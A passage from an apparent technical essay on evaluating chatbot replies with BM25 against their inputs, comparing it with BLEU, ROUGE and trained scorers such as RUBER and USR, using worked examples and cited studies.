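Reply C, the echo, also has twelve words, and eleven of them match. Each match adds $2.2/2.5 = 0.88$ of its IDF to the score. The eleven IDFs add up to 38.65, so C scores 34.01.

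| Reply | Words shared with the input | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| A (treats) | greyhound, stairs, the (twice) | 12.85 |
| B (tyres) | the (twice) | 0.64 |
| C (echo) | all except "my" | 34.01 |
| D (racers) | none | 0 |
| E ("I don't know") | none | 0 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L rank B first, but BM25 scores it far below A. BM25 also ranks the echo first and gives D, a good reply, the same score as "I don't know". Whether BM25 tracks relevance therefore depends on how often real replies resemble C and D.

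### Choices that change the score

Two developers can both report BM25 for the same replies and get different numbers, because the formula leaves several decisions open.

One choice is which text to use as the query. Penha and Hauff (2023), in *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize*, note that a conversation used as a query is often longer than the reply, whereas search engines usually match short queries with long documents. Even so, there is a reason to keep the reply as the document. The length adjustment and the saturation apply only to the document, so if the reply were the query, the formula would not limit the score of a long or repetitive one. Suppose a chatbot gave reply A and then added 27 more words, none of them in the message. Its score would fall from 12.85 to about 5.8 with the reply as the document, but would not change with the reply as the query.

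A variant called BM25Q applies saturation and length normalisation to both texts. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, tested it on long questions that require reasoning to match with a document. BM25Q scored 14.8 out of 100 on a measure of how well the first ten results are ordered, compared with 13.7 for ordinary BM25. The gain came from the longest queries. The advantage mostly disappeared on five other sets of search tests.

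The evaluator must also decide how much of the conversation to include in the input. In a chat, the last message may make little sense alone. If the greyhound's owner added "Only going up, though", and that message were the whole input, reply A would score only for the word "up". Including earlier turns brings back "greyhound" and "stairs", but it also raises the score of a reply that returns to a topic the speakers have left.

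Evidence from systems that look up passages favours short queries. *MTRAG* (2025), a collection of conversations for testing such systems, found that searching with the whole conversation, or even a few turns of it, was consistently worse than searching with the user's last turn. The longer queries often retrieved the same passages repeatedly. Because some last turns make no sense alone, the researchers had a language model rewrite them as complete questions. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), a competition entry, joined the last turn to a rewrite by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the combination worked better than either part alone. A developer could score replies against such a rewrite, but the score would then depend on another model's output instead of being simple arithmetic on the two texts.

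Longer inputs also repeat words. According to Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, many programs count a query word each time it occurs, so a history that mentions the greyhound five times gives "greyhound" five times the weight. The version that Hwang and colleagues use counts each distinct word once. The greyhound message repeats no words, so both methods give the same score for it.

The collection that supplies the IDF can matter more than either decision. If the 10,000 replies came from a forum for greyhound owners and 2,000 of them contained "greyhound", the word's IDF would drop from 6.86 to 1.61 and reply A would score 7.60. Both IDFs are valid, since a word that is common on a forum is weaker evidence that a reply there fits one particular message. A developer should not take the IDF from the chatbot's own output, because the counts and the average length would change with every new version,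 and the same reply to the same message could then get a different score.

Before counting matches, a program needs a rule for which words to treat as the same. Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that "climbing" in a reply matches "climb" in the message. Stopword removal deletes very common words such as "the". Hwang and colleagues do neither, while *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026), which uses BM25 to search old chat logs, does both. Removing stopwords would lower reply B's score from 0.64 to 0.

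These settings had a large effect in *MultiReQA* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2020), where BM25 had to pick the sentence that answers a question from thousands of sentences. On questions that people had typed into Google, it put a correct sentence first 10% of the time with the text split into ordinary words, and 25% of the time with the text standardised and split into the word pieces that BERT uses.

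The details of the formula seem to matter less. Kamphuis et al. compared eight versions on three collections of news articles and found no significant differences in search quality, and they remark that the choice of stopwords often matters more. The values of $k_1$ and $b$ also vary between programs, and the theory gives no guidance on them. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values of $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 and of $b$ between 0.5 and 0.8 usually work well, while Kamphuis et al. and Sharifymoghaddam et al. use 0.9 and 0.4, the defaults of their software. Those defaults would give the greyhound replies almost the same scores: 12.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 36.4 for C. A paper that reports BM25 for replies should still state all these choices, because even small changes in the scores make them useless for comparison between papers.

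### Why raw scores cannot be compared across inputs

A BM25 score of 12.85 can't be interpreted on its own. Suppose someone asks "Do you like tea?" and the chatbot answers "I love tea." If 100 of the 10,000 replies contain "tea", the answer scores 6.3, about half of A's score, though it is just as good a reply. It scores lower because the tea question has only one rare word to match, while the greyhound message has six.

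The score is a sum over the input's words, so it has no fixed maximum. The highest possible score rises with the number of words in the input and with their rarity. *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023) reports scores from 0 to 98 across its search queries, with a mean of 7. If a developer averages raw scores over a test set, long messages with unusual words will dominate the average.

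The derivation explains why BM25 scores were not designed to be comparable across queries. Robertson and Zaragoza drop every part of the calculation that is the same for all documents under one query, because it cannot affect their order. Those parts differ between queries, and without them the score cannot be converted back into a probability of relevance. Robertson and Zaragoza also say that some of them would be very hard to estimate.

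One remedy is to replace the score with the reply's rank among random replies. For each input, a program draws $M$ human replies to other inputs, scores them all against this input, and finds the share that the chatbot's reply beats, with a tie counting as half:

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big([s_m < s] + \tfrac{1}{2}[s_m = s]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the score of the chatbot's reply, $s_m$ is the score of the random reply $m$, and each square bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The result always lies between 0 and 1, however long the input is. A chatbot that ignored its inputs but otherwise wrote like the people in the collection would average about 0.5. This is the random-pair test applied to one reply at a time. It is also similar to the standard test for programs that choose a reply from a list. *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for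 Dialogues* (2022) describes that test, which measures the share of conversations in which the correct reply is among the program's top few choices out of a fixed number of candidates.

In the invented collection, at most 230 of the 10,000 replies contain any of the message's six rarer words. The rest share only common words with it, which could hardly add up to 12.85, so reply A would get a $p$ of about 0.98 or more. Replies D and E would get 0.20 at most, because the 6,000 replies that contain "the" all score higher than 0. Ranking puts all inputs on one scale, but it doesn't correct a wrong score. It also hides the size of the gap between replies, so A and C would look nearly equal. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) subtracts the mean score for a query and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the gap, and a developer could do the same with the random replies.

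The other remedy is to divide the reply's score by the score of the recorded human reply to the same input. A result of 1 would mean that the chatbot's reply shares as much weighted vocabulary with the input as the human reply does. This method again needs a reference reply, but only to set the scale. *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems* (2024) similarly divides each sentence's BM25 score by the highest score any sentence gets for the same search.

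Dividing a single reply's score by the human reply's score can give badly misleading results, as the greyhound example shows. The human reply, "Mine was the same until I put carpet on the steps", is a good one, but it scores only 0.66 because the only word it shares with the message is "the". Dividing by 0.66 gives A 19.4, C 51 and B, the reply about tyres, 0.97, which makes B look almost exactly as relevant as the human reply. If the program removed stopwords, the human score would be 0 and the division impossible. It is safer to average the chatbot's scores and the human scores over the whole test set and then divide the first average by the second, because a few near-zero human scores then have little effect. Long inputs still count for more in both averages.

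A developer with no human replies can divide a reply's score by the highest score the formula allows for the input. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), which matches questions to web pages, does this by dividing by $(k_1 + 1)$ times the sum of the query words' IDFs. For the greyhound message, this maximum is a little over 85. Reply A gets about 0.15, and even C, the echo, gets only 0.39. No reply can reach 1, because repeating words to raise their counts also makes the reply longer. The method probably overcorrects for long inputs, since a good reply to a long message repeats only a few of its words. *BMX* (2024), which describes a variant of BM25, uses a cruder maximum that treats every query word as if only one document contained it, so the maximum depends on the number of words in the query and the size of the collection.

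### Scoring replies and finding them

Most chatbot papers that mention BM25 use it to find text, not to score replies. Sordoni and colleagues and Galley and colleagues used it to search Twitter for extra references. *The JDDC Corpus* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses BM25 as a simple chatbot for an online shop. The program compares a customer's new message and the last two rounds of conversation with the stored messages of earlier customers, then answers with the reply that the best match received. The BM25 score there measures how similar two customers' messages are and does not compare the reply with the message. The researchers judged the replies with BLEU and ROUGE.

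BM25 can also fetch documents for another program to use. In *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), it picks 100 documents for each query, and language models then rerank them. So a sentence such as "we use BM25" in a paper about a chatbot doesn't show that anyone measured the relevance of its replies.

Search also requires less of the formula because it compares documents for one query at a time. Only their order matters, so the scores don't need a common scale across queries. The same is true when a program picks the highest-scoring of several candidate replies to one message. Raw BM25 scores are not enough for reporting an average over a thousand messages, because that requires scores that are comparable across messages.

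## What BM25 adds to the other scores, and where it fails

There are four arguments for adding BM25 to the usual chatbot scores. First, relevance is a relation between a reply and its input, so a relevance score has to include the input. Second, people who answer a message tend to reuse its distinctive words. Third, BM25 gives rare words more weight, and a shared rare word such as "greyhound" is better evidence that a reply belongs to a message than a shared "the". Fourth, BM25 takes little compute, is reproducible, and needs no recorded human reply.

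A relevance score clearly has to include the input, since every definition of relevance involves the message being answered. BLEU uses the input only indirectly, through a reference that a person wrote in answer to it, and a reply can copy most of that reference without answering the message, as reply B, the one about tyres, does. Including the input is only a minimum requirement, though, since a formula that compared the number of letters in the input and the reply would also meet it.

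BM25 also takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. Hwang and colleagues chose it over a neural search method because anyone with the same texts can reproduce its results without a particular version of an embedding model. A language-model judge depends on a model that its developer may change or withdraw. BM25 has its own settings, but a paper can list them in a sentence or two.

The argument for using BM25 to measure relevance depends on the claims that relevant replies reuse the input's words and that rare shared words are strong evidence of relevance.

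### How often replies reuse the input's words

Human replies share more words with their inputs than random replies do. Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz (2021) measured this on Twitter conversations and Ubuntu technical-support chats in *On the Use of Linguistic Features for the Evaluation of Generative Dialogue*. For each reply, they calculated the share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, minus very common ones) that had a synonym in the conversation so far.

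| Source of the replies | Ubuntu | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human reply | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| A human reply picked at random | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| A program that always answers "I don't know" | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| A simple neural chatbot | 0.35 | 0.33 |

About a third of the content words in a real reply have a counterpart in the input, compared with a fifth or less in a random one. This supports the claim, but the other two-thirds are new. "I don't know" comes close to the human replies on Ubuntu, presumably because long technical chats often contain "know" or a synonym. BM25 would mostly avoid that mistake, because "know" is common and gets a low weight. The last row is more worrying, because the simple chatbot shared more with its inputs than people did, although about 64% of its Ubuntu replies were only one or two words long.

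Speakers also tend to reuse each other's words when they return to something they have already talked about, a habit that *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) describes as lexical entrainment. The same paper notes that these repeated mentions become more concise as people go on. This is a problem for BM25, because the most concise way to mention something again is a pronoun, and pronouns tend to replace the words that BM25 weights most heavily. The reference about carpet opens with "Mine", meaning "my greyhound". If a friend replied "Has it seen a vet?", the reply would be relevant but would share only "it" and "a" with the message.

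Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2021), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search*, call repetition "a type of relevance feedback". They analysed more than 150,000 transcripts from 16 collections and counted how often each speaker used a term that the other had introduced, ignoring very common words. They argue that a speaker who repeats a term endorses the other's topic. In one of their examples, someone mentions having liked horror films as a child. The other person answers that *Misery* is creepy but good, and adds that they only recently got into horror. Only the second sentence of the reply counts as repetition, though the first responds just as well. The researchers used repetition to measure who follows whose lead in a conversation, and did not test whether replies with more repetition are more relevant.

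Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz give a shorter example of a good reply with no shared words. One speaker asks, "So, any hobbies? It's soccer and badminton with me." "Yodelling" is a good answer, "My hobbies are my hobbies" adds no information, and "Asphalt" is irrelevant. BM25 would rank "My hobbies are my hobbies" first and give the other two 0. Reply D, about retired racers, gets 0 for the same reason.

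Matching synonyms wouldn't help with D, since "racers" is not a synonym of "greyhound". Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz also tried embeddings, measuring how close each new word in a reply was to the nearest word in the input. Human replies scored about the same as random ones on this measure.

### How much a shared rare word proves

A defender of BM25 can concede all this and say that a shared rare word is strong evidence for relevance, while its absence is only weak evidence against. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that one in five relevant replies to the greyhound message contains "greyhound", and that one in a thousand replies to other messages does. Finding the word in a reply then multiplies the odds that the reply is relevant by

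$$\frac{P(\text{greyhound} \mid \text{relevant})}{P(\text{greyhound} \mid \text{irrelevant})} = \frac{0.2}{0.001} = 200$$

Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8. A developer should therefore treat a high BM25 score as strong evidence that a reply is relevant, and a score of 0, like D's, as very weak evidence that it isn't.

The defence works for single replies but causes problems when developers average the scores. A chatbot that often explains things, as D does, would get a lower average than one that keeps mentioning greyhounds and stairs. Comparing each chatbot with human replies to the same inputs helps, because people write replies like D too, but the developer still can't tell whether a gap between the chatbot's scores and the human ones comes from irrelevance or from better explanations.

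The figure of one in a thousand has a deeper problem, because BM25 estimates how common a word is in irrelevant texts from the whole collection. This makes sense for a search engine, where nearly all the documents have nothing to do with the query. But a chatbot bases its reply on the message, so its irrelevant replies often mention greyhounds too. If one in ten of them contained the word, the ratio would be 0.2/0.1, or 2, instead of 200. The word would then be weak evidence of relevance, but BM25 would still give it a weight of 6.86.

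BM25 should be good at catching a chatbot that ignores its inputs, or a software fault that sends replies to the wrong conversations, because the replies in both cases resemble randomly chosen ones. It should be much worse at judging a chatbot that stays on topic and makes subtler mistakes. Nearly all current chatbots are like this, so the failures BM25 detects best are now uncommon.

### Replies that copy, contradict or dodge

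Reply C, the echo, has a BM25 score of 34.01, while reply A, the advice about treats, scores 12.85. A developer who trained a chatbot to raise its BM25 score would therefore get a lot of echoes. See and colleagues had a similar problem when they steered a chatbot's replies towards the other speaker's last message and the replies stopped making sense.

One remedy is to cap each score at the human level. If $\bar{h}$ is the average BM25 score of the human replies in the test set, a reply with score $s$ gets

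$$s' = \min(s, \bar{h})$$

Suppose $\bar{h}$ is 6. Replies A and C both get 6, B gets 0.64, and D and E stay at 0. The cap removes the reward for copying beyond the human level, but the echo is still tied for first place. Capping at the score of the human reply to the same message would be worse, because the carpet reply scores so low that B would look as good as A. Dividing by that score is worse for the same reason.

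A program can also flag copied text directly. Ten of the echo's eleven bigrams occur in the message, compared with one of A's eight. In the data of Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz, the average share for human replies was about 6% on Ubuntu and 7% on Twitter, so a developer could safely set the threshold far above that and still catch C. But the check can miss a lightly reworded copy. "Your sister's greyhound won't climb stairs" shares no bigram with the message and scores 20.8, still well above A. Some good replies also repeat the message, such as a question that checks whether the chatbot has understood.

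Contradictions are harder to catch. "Glad the greyhound loves to climb the stairs" gets the message backwards and scores 20.2. The version of BM25 used here cannot give a score below 0, so a contradiction always scores at least as high as a reply on another subject. Some other scores can be lower for a contradiction than for an unrelated reply. *PMIScore* (2026) uses language models to estimate pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a reply becomes once the input is known. The result is 0 for an unrelated reply and can be negative for one that conflicts with the input.

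BM25's defenders can fairly say that getting a fact wrong is different from being irrelevant, and that developers should use another score for errors. That score could come from a network that classifies pairs of sentences as agreeing, contradicting or neither. Krishnappa and colleagues used one to compare chatbot answers with Reddit replies. A developer could compare the answers with the input instead, but would lose the simplicity that made BM25 attractive.

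That defence doesn't cover replies that dodge a question, because dodging is a failure of relevance under almost any account. When the man in the earlier example asks about the rent of a flat, BM25 would give the reply "Everyone asks me about the rent" credit for the fairly rare word "rent", but it would give the recorded answer, $200 a month, a score near zero.

### What tests of search suggest

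Search researchers have tested BM25 far more than chatbot researchers have, and one of their tests bears directly on whether a question shares words with its answer. For *COUGH*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 15,919 frequently asked questions about Covid-19, with their answers, from 55 websites. They had people paraphrase some of the questions to imitate users' queries. They then tested how well BM25 could find a suitable item for each of 1,201 paraphrases by comparing the paraphrase with the stored questions, the stored answers, or both joined together.

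At least three people rated each match from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (a perfect match). In the main results, an item counts as good if its average rating is 3 or more. A stricter version requires an average above 3.

| What BM25 searched | Good item ranked first, main labels | Good item ranked first, strict labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stored questions | 60.4% | 43.3% |
| Stored answers | 33.4% | 21.0% |
| Both | 56.9% | 37.6% |

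A chatbot's reply corresponds to the stored answer. BM25 succeeded 33% of the time when choosing from thousands of English items, which shows that questions and their answers share informative words. It did much better than an off-the-shelf neural network that compared whole sentences (13.5%), but that network reached 52.0% after the researchers trained it on the collection. BM25 found a similar question about twice as often as it found an answer, under both sets of labels.

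The gap between the results on questions and on answers probably exaggerates how hard it is to match answers. The paraphrases were made from the stored questions, so they naturally resembled them. The answers averaged 114 words and often went off topic, which few chat replies are long enough to do. The raters also judged only items that at least one of four search methods had ranked in its top ten. BM25 on answers alone was not one of the four, so any good answer that only it found counted as a mistake.

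Guo and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that BM25 is particularly strong when the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers. Such writers tend to reuse the answer's words. The table shows the five collections on which the researchers also trained neural networks. BM25 searched each candidate sentence together with its surrounding passage, and the last two columns give the share of questions for which a correct sentence ranked first.

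| Collection | Word overlap, question and passage | BM25 | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74% | 43.3% | 32.6% |
| SQuAD | 56% | 65.3% | 66.8% |
| SearchQA | 55% | 35.9% | 31.5% |
| HotpotQA | 49% | 20.4% | 32.1% |
| Natural Questions | 37% | 25.3% | 38.0% |

BM25 won or came close where the overlap was above 50%, and lost by about 12 points on the other two datasets. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google without knowing the answer. Conversation is more like Natural Questions, since the greyhound's owner doesn't know what the reply will be when she writes her message. A chat reply also has no surrounding passage that might supply more matching words.

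Poetry is an extreme case, because a poem can be about something without naming it. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) compares ten systems for searching classical Arabic poems, with a judge rating the results on seven aspects. BM25 ranked last overall but first on how closely the results repeated the query's wording, scoring 4.26 on one collection and 4.48 on the other. It trailed the best system most, by 1.1 to 1.2 points, on understanding metaphor and covering the query's meaning. Chat is less figurative than classical poetry, but some chat replies, such as D, also address the subject only indirectly.

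### Irrelevant replies that share the input's words

Sai and colleagues had people write irrelevant replies that reuse words from the conversation, which are a harder test than random replies. Their collection, DailyDialog++, has five of these replies for each of 11,429 inputs. The writers could use the conversation's words directly, or indirectly through synonyms, antonyms, words with two meanings, or words that often occur nearby. Two other people checked each reply and changed or removed any that could pass as relevant, and a third made a final check.

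In the conversation about push-ups, the speaker also calls them a piece of cake, and another of the misleading replies is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" BM25 would rank this reply above the relevant one, "Start your timer, here we go", because it shares "piece" and "cake" with the conversation, while the relevant reply shares no words with it. If the developer used only the last message, "Yeah!", as the input, BM25 would give both replies 0.

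Sai and colleagues tested BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and similar scores only on telling relevant replies from random ones, and did not test BM25. Half the replies were relevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a single reference, BLEU-4 was right 51% of the time and BERTScore, the best of them, 64%. More references raised the best result to about 70%. These figures slightly overstate the scores' accuracy, because the researchers chose each score's cut-off between relevant and irrelevant replies to minimise its errors.

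They then tried four trained scorers, all neural networks that estimate whether a reply belongs with its input, on the misleading replies. None was trained on misleading replies. RUBER-Large is a bigger version of RUBER, BERT+DNN adds a small network on top of BERT, and DEB is BERT with further training on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

| Scorer | Accuracy, random replies | Accuracy, misleading replies | Accuracy on misleading replies after training on both kinds |
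|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 75% | 60% | 87% |
| RUBER | 78% | 65% | 84% |
| RUBER-Large | 82% | 69% | 87% |
| DEB | 88% | 67% | 93% |

Every scorer lost at least 13 points on the misleading replies, and each accepted most of them as relevant. Although the scorers read the input, they still relied on shared and related words. When the researchers jumbled the words of relevant replies, DEB still accepted 69% and the other three accepted between 71% and 77%. BM25 would give each jumbled reply the same score as the original because it ignores word order.

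Without a reference, BM25 would probably beat guessing on the random replies, but it could easily do worse than guessing on the misleading ones, because the instructions pushed writers to reuse the input's words in the irrelevant replies and not in the relevant ones. A trained scorer can learn from that kind of mistake. Adding misleading replies for just 100 conversations to DEB's training data raised the share of misleading replies it identified from 46% to 71%. BM25 has only $k_1$, $b$ and the word weights to adjust, and none of these can make a shared word lower a reply's score.

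These replies are artificial, and a chatbot's real mistakes are unlikely to depend on the double meaning of "push up". The test is still useful because it distinguishes relevance from shared words, which a test using random replies cannot do.

### Tests against human ratings of relevance

No published study seems to score chatbot replies against their inputs with BM25 and compare the results with human ratings of relevance. Dialogue papers also don't seem to report BM25 between input and reply alongside BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and MoverScore. Feng and colleagues studied the relevance of replies and compared their own score with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and ChatGPT, among others, but not with BM25. Krishnappa and colleagues' random-pair test included 21 automatic scores, but not BM25.

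The second experiment by Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz comes closest to a direct test. They combined two measures of overlap between reply and input: the share of the reply's content words that have a synonym in the input, and BLEU's clipped precision for runs of two, three and four words, calculated against the input instead of a reference. They trained a simple model to weight the measures so that real replies scored above random ones, without using any human ratings.

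The test set was 1,000 film dialogues. For each, three people rated the relevance of the real reply from 1 to 5, and three rated a random one. The overlap model's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.28 after training on Twitter, 0.29 after training on Ubuntu chats and 0.31 after training on other film dialogues. The correlation was 0.06 for BLEU-4, −0.04 for ROUGE and −0.02 for METEOR. It was 0.60 for a version of BERT trained on human ratings of the same kind of dialogue.

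This supports comparing the reply with the input, because a crude count of shared words, learned on tweets, correlated with people's judgements of film dialogue far better than three established scores did. But half of the rated replies were random, so much of the 0.3 correlation may come from detecting replies taken from a different scene, which BM25 should also do well. The experiment doesn't show how well word overlap would score several on-topic replies from good chatbots.

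The measures also differ from BM25 in that they count synonyms and runs of words, and they give "greyhound" no more weight than any other content word. BM25's weighting might raise the correlation, but ignoring synonyms might lower it. Running BM25 on the same film dialogues and on DailyDialog++ would answer much of this question and take an ordinary computer a few minutes.

### Reading the scores side by side

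BLEU alone can give worse replies higher scores. *Self-Attention-Based Message-Relevant Response Generation for Neural Conversation Model* (Kim, Kong and Lee, 2018) compared seven ways of generating replies with a network trained on film subtitles. The method with the highest BLEU, 3.38 out of 100, got the worst ratings. Two raters judged 171 of its 199 replies bad, meaning unacceptable or not a complete sentence. The standard method had the lowest BLEU, 0.97, but only 66 bad replies, though most of the rest were generic.

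The results of the high-BLEU method are also a reason for caution about BM25. The method generated several candidate replies and chose among them partly by using a second network to estimate how well each reply predicted the message. This favoured replies closely linked to the input, and people liked the results less. The candidates may have been poor, but a developer who selects replies by BM25 also risks choosing replies that people like less.

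The table applies when a developer has scored each reply against the input with BM25 and against a reference with the other scores. BM25 scores are "high" or "low" compared with those of human replies to the same inputs, and the other scores are "high" or "low" compared with those of random pairs.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| High BM25, low BLEU and ROUGE | The reply is on the message's topic but differs from the reference in wording or content, like A | Whether the reply answers the message or only repeats it, like C |
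| Low BM25, high BLEU and ROUGE | The reply resembles a reference that shares few words with the message | Whether the reply kept the part of the reference that made it an answer. B did not |
| High on all of them | The reply is on topic and close to what a person said | Whether a changed word, such as "after" for "until", has reversed the meaning |
| Low BM25, BLEU and ROUGE, high BERTScore or MoverScore | The reply may paraphrase the reference | Whether it has swapped in an opposite, or a wrong name or number |
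| Low on all of them | Very little. The reply may be good but unexpected, like D, generic, like E, or off topic | Which of these it is |
| A chatbot's average BM25 is far above that of human replies | The chatbot copies or restates its inputs | Whether a particular reply is bad, since a question that checks understanding also repeats the message |
| A chatbot's average BM25 is no higher for true pairs than for random pairs | The chatbot ignores its inputs or gives generic replies | Whether its replies are relevant but use other words, unless human replies pass the same test |

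## Trained scorers and language-model judges that compare reply and input

BM25 gives reply D, "Poor thing, retired racers often never learned how", a score of 0 because nothing in the formula connects racers with greyhounds. A neural network can learn that connection from text. Training it on thousands of rated replies would teach it relevance directly, but ratings are expensive, and Yeh and colleagues warn that a scorer trained on them may fit the topics and chatbots in the ratings too closely.

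Most trained scorers therefore learn from ordinary conversations. An input paired with the reply a person really gave is a positive example, and the same input paired with a random reply from another conversation is a negative example. The network learns to score true pairs above random ones, so the random-pair test becomes a training method.

### RUBER's two scorers

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2018) is an early scorer of this kind, and several later ones extend it. The name stands for "Referenced metric and Unreferenced metric Blended Evaluation Routine", and the two metrics are separate programs.

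The unreferenced scorer compares the reply with the input. A recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary, goes through each text forwards and backwards. The final summaries give one vector for the input, $\mathbf{c}$, and one for the reply, $\mathbf{r}$. A small network takes both vectors and the number $\mathbf{c}^\top M \mathbf{r}$, where $M$ is a table of weights learned in training. That number combines every feature of the input with every feature of the reply, so the network can learn that a certain kind of answer goes with a certain kind of question even if the two look nothing alike. The small network outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1.

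Training minimises a penalty on each true reply $r$ and random reply $r^-$ to the same input:

$$J = \max\{0,\; 0.05 - s(c, r) + s(c, r^-)\}$$

If the true reply scores 0.70 and the random one 0.40, the penalty is 0 and the pair doesn't change the scorer. If they score 0.52 and 0.50, the penalty is 0.03, and training pushes the two scores apart. Tao and colleagues trained the scorer on about 1.45 million pairs from Douban, a Chinese online forum.

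The referenced scorer needs no training apart from its word embeddings. For each embedding dimension, it takes the highest and lowest values among the reply's words. It does the same for the reference and compares the two vectors by cosine similarity.

Nine volunteers rated two chatbots' replies to 300 messages as bad, borderline or good. One chatbot picked existing replies from a database, and the other wrote its own. The table shows Pearson correlations with the average rating.

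| Score | Compares the reply with | Chatbot that picks replies | Chatbot that writes replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | Reference | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Cosine similarity | Reference | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Cosine similarity | Input | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Trained network | Input | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Average of the two RUBER scorers | Both | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| One volunteer with another | | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The trained network, which used no reference, did better than any reference-based score, and the blend came close to the agreement between two individual volunteers. Training helped a lot with the first chatbot, where plain similarity to the input reached only 0.23, but much less with the second.

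Some of what the network learned was specific to Douban. When Tao and colleagues applied it unchanged to 150 replies from another Chinese forum, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with human ratings, compared with 0.27 for cosine similarity between reply and input. The volunteers rated their satisfaction with a reply, which is broader than relevance.

### BERT-RUBER and USR

In *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the unreferenced scorer one component at a time. They trained each version on about 22,000 true pairs from DailyDialog and tested it on 300 chatbot replies that people had rated for appropriateness.

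RUBER's original design had a Pearson correlation of 0.28 with the ratings. Replacing its fixed word embeddings with BERT's raised this to 0.38. Replacing the recurrent network with a maximum over the word vectors raised it to 0.41, since BERT's vectors already reflect each word's context. The largest gain, to 0.55, came from a new training goal, which was to estimate the probability *p* that a pair is true, with a penalty of $-\log p$ for a true pair and $-\log(1-p)$ for a random one. The same training goal and maximum gave only 0.25 with the old embeddings, so the improvements depended on each other.

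*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses a similar method for one part of a larger score. It further trains RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to tell true replies from random ones, then scores a reply by the probability that it is the true one. This part is called dialogue retrieval, because choosing the right reply from a list is a retrieval task. The paper uses two collections: Topical-Chat, where speakers discuss given facts, and PersonaChat, where they talk in line with an assigned personality. The network's input includes the fact or personality along with the conversation.

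Six dialogue researchers rated, among other qualities, whether a reply was a valid continuation of the conversation, which is close to relevance. On PersonaChat, the retrieval score's Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.56, compared with 0.26 for METEOR, the best reference-based score, and an average of 0.61 between two raters. On Topical-Chat, the retrieval score's lead was smaller, at 0.37 to 0.30, and the correlation between raters was 0.56. Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the larger lead on PersonaChat to the mistakes weak chatbots make there. These chatbots usually fail by ignoring the conversation or the personality, and the network learned to detect those mistakes.

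### What random replies teach

A reply taken at random from another conversation is nearly always about something else, so a network can separate true pairs from random ones mostly by topic, and training does little to make it learn more. BM25 relies on a similar comparison, since it weights each word according to how common it is in a collection of mostly unrelated texts. Both methods measure how much better a reply suits this input than a typical reply would. The trained network can represent topic more fully, because it can learn that racers go with greyhounds. It would probably score A and D high, B low, and C high as well, because an echo is entirely on topic.

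The scorers' failures are evidence for this. Sai and colleagues found that four such scorers accepted most of the irrelevant replies that people had written to share words with the conversation. The scorers also accepted most relevant replies whose words had been jumbled.

Further evidence comes from *MME-CRS*, which won a 2022 competition for dialogue scores. It combines scorers for fluency, relevance, topic, engagement and specificity. The relevance scorer was trained on true and mismatched pairs of inputs and replies, while the topic scorer uses a network of related concepts to follow how the subject changes. The full combination had an average Spearman correlation of 0.310 with human ratings. Removing the relevance scorer lowered this to 0.295, removing the topic scorer lowered it to 0.278, and removing both lowered it to 0.111. Each scorer could largely make up for the loss of the other,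 as one would expect if the relevance scorer mainly measures topic.

Better negative examples should help. For each mismatched pair, *MME-CRS* drew ten random replies, ranked them by similarity to the real reply and used the middle one, on the grounds that most random replies are too easy to reject. *PONE* (2020) adds that such training sets contain very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. Choosing harder negatives risks including replies that are actually good. For example, "Poor thing, is he hurt?" might come from a conversation about a cat, but it would be a good reply to the greyhound message, so using it as a negative example would teach the network something false.

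### Mutual information and its kinship with IDF

Mehri and Eskenazi note that generic replies should get a score of about 0.5 from their retrieval network. "I don't know" turns up in true and random pairs alike, so the network can't tell which kind of pair it is looking at. The reason becomes exact with a little algebra. Suppose training uses one random pair for every true pair. Let $p(r \mid c)$ be the probability that a person gives reply $r$ to input $c$, and $p(r)$ the probability of that reply across all inputs. A perfectly trained classifier would output

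$$P(\text{true} \mid c, r) = \frac{p(r \mid c)}{p(r \mid c) + p(r)}$$

A reply that is 50 times likelier after this input than in general gets 50/51, or 0.98. A generic reply, equally likely everywhere, gets 0.5. The output depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of input and reply:

$$\text{PMI}(c, r) = \log \frac{p(r \mid c)}{p(r)}$$

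Dividing by $p(r)$ penalises generic replies. A score based on $p(r \mid c)$ alone would favour "I don't know", which is a fairly likely reply to almost anything.

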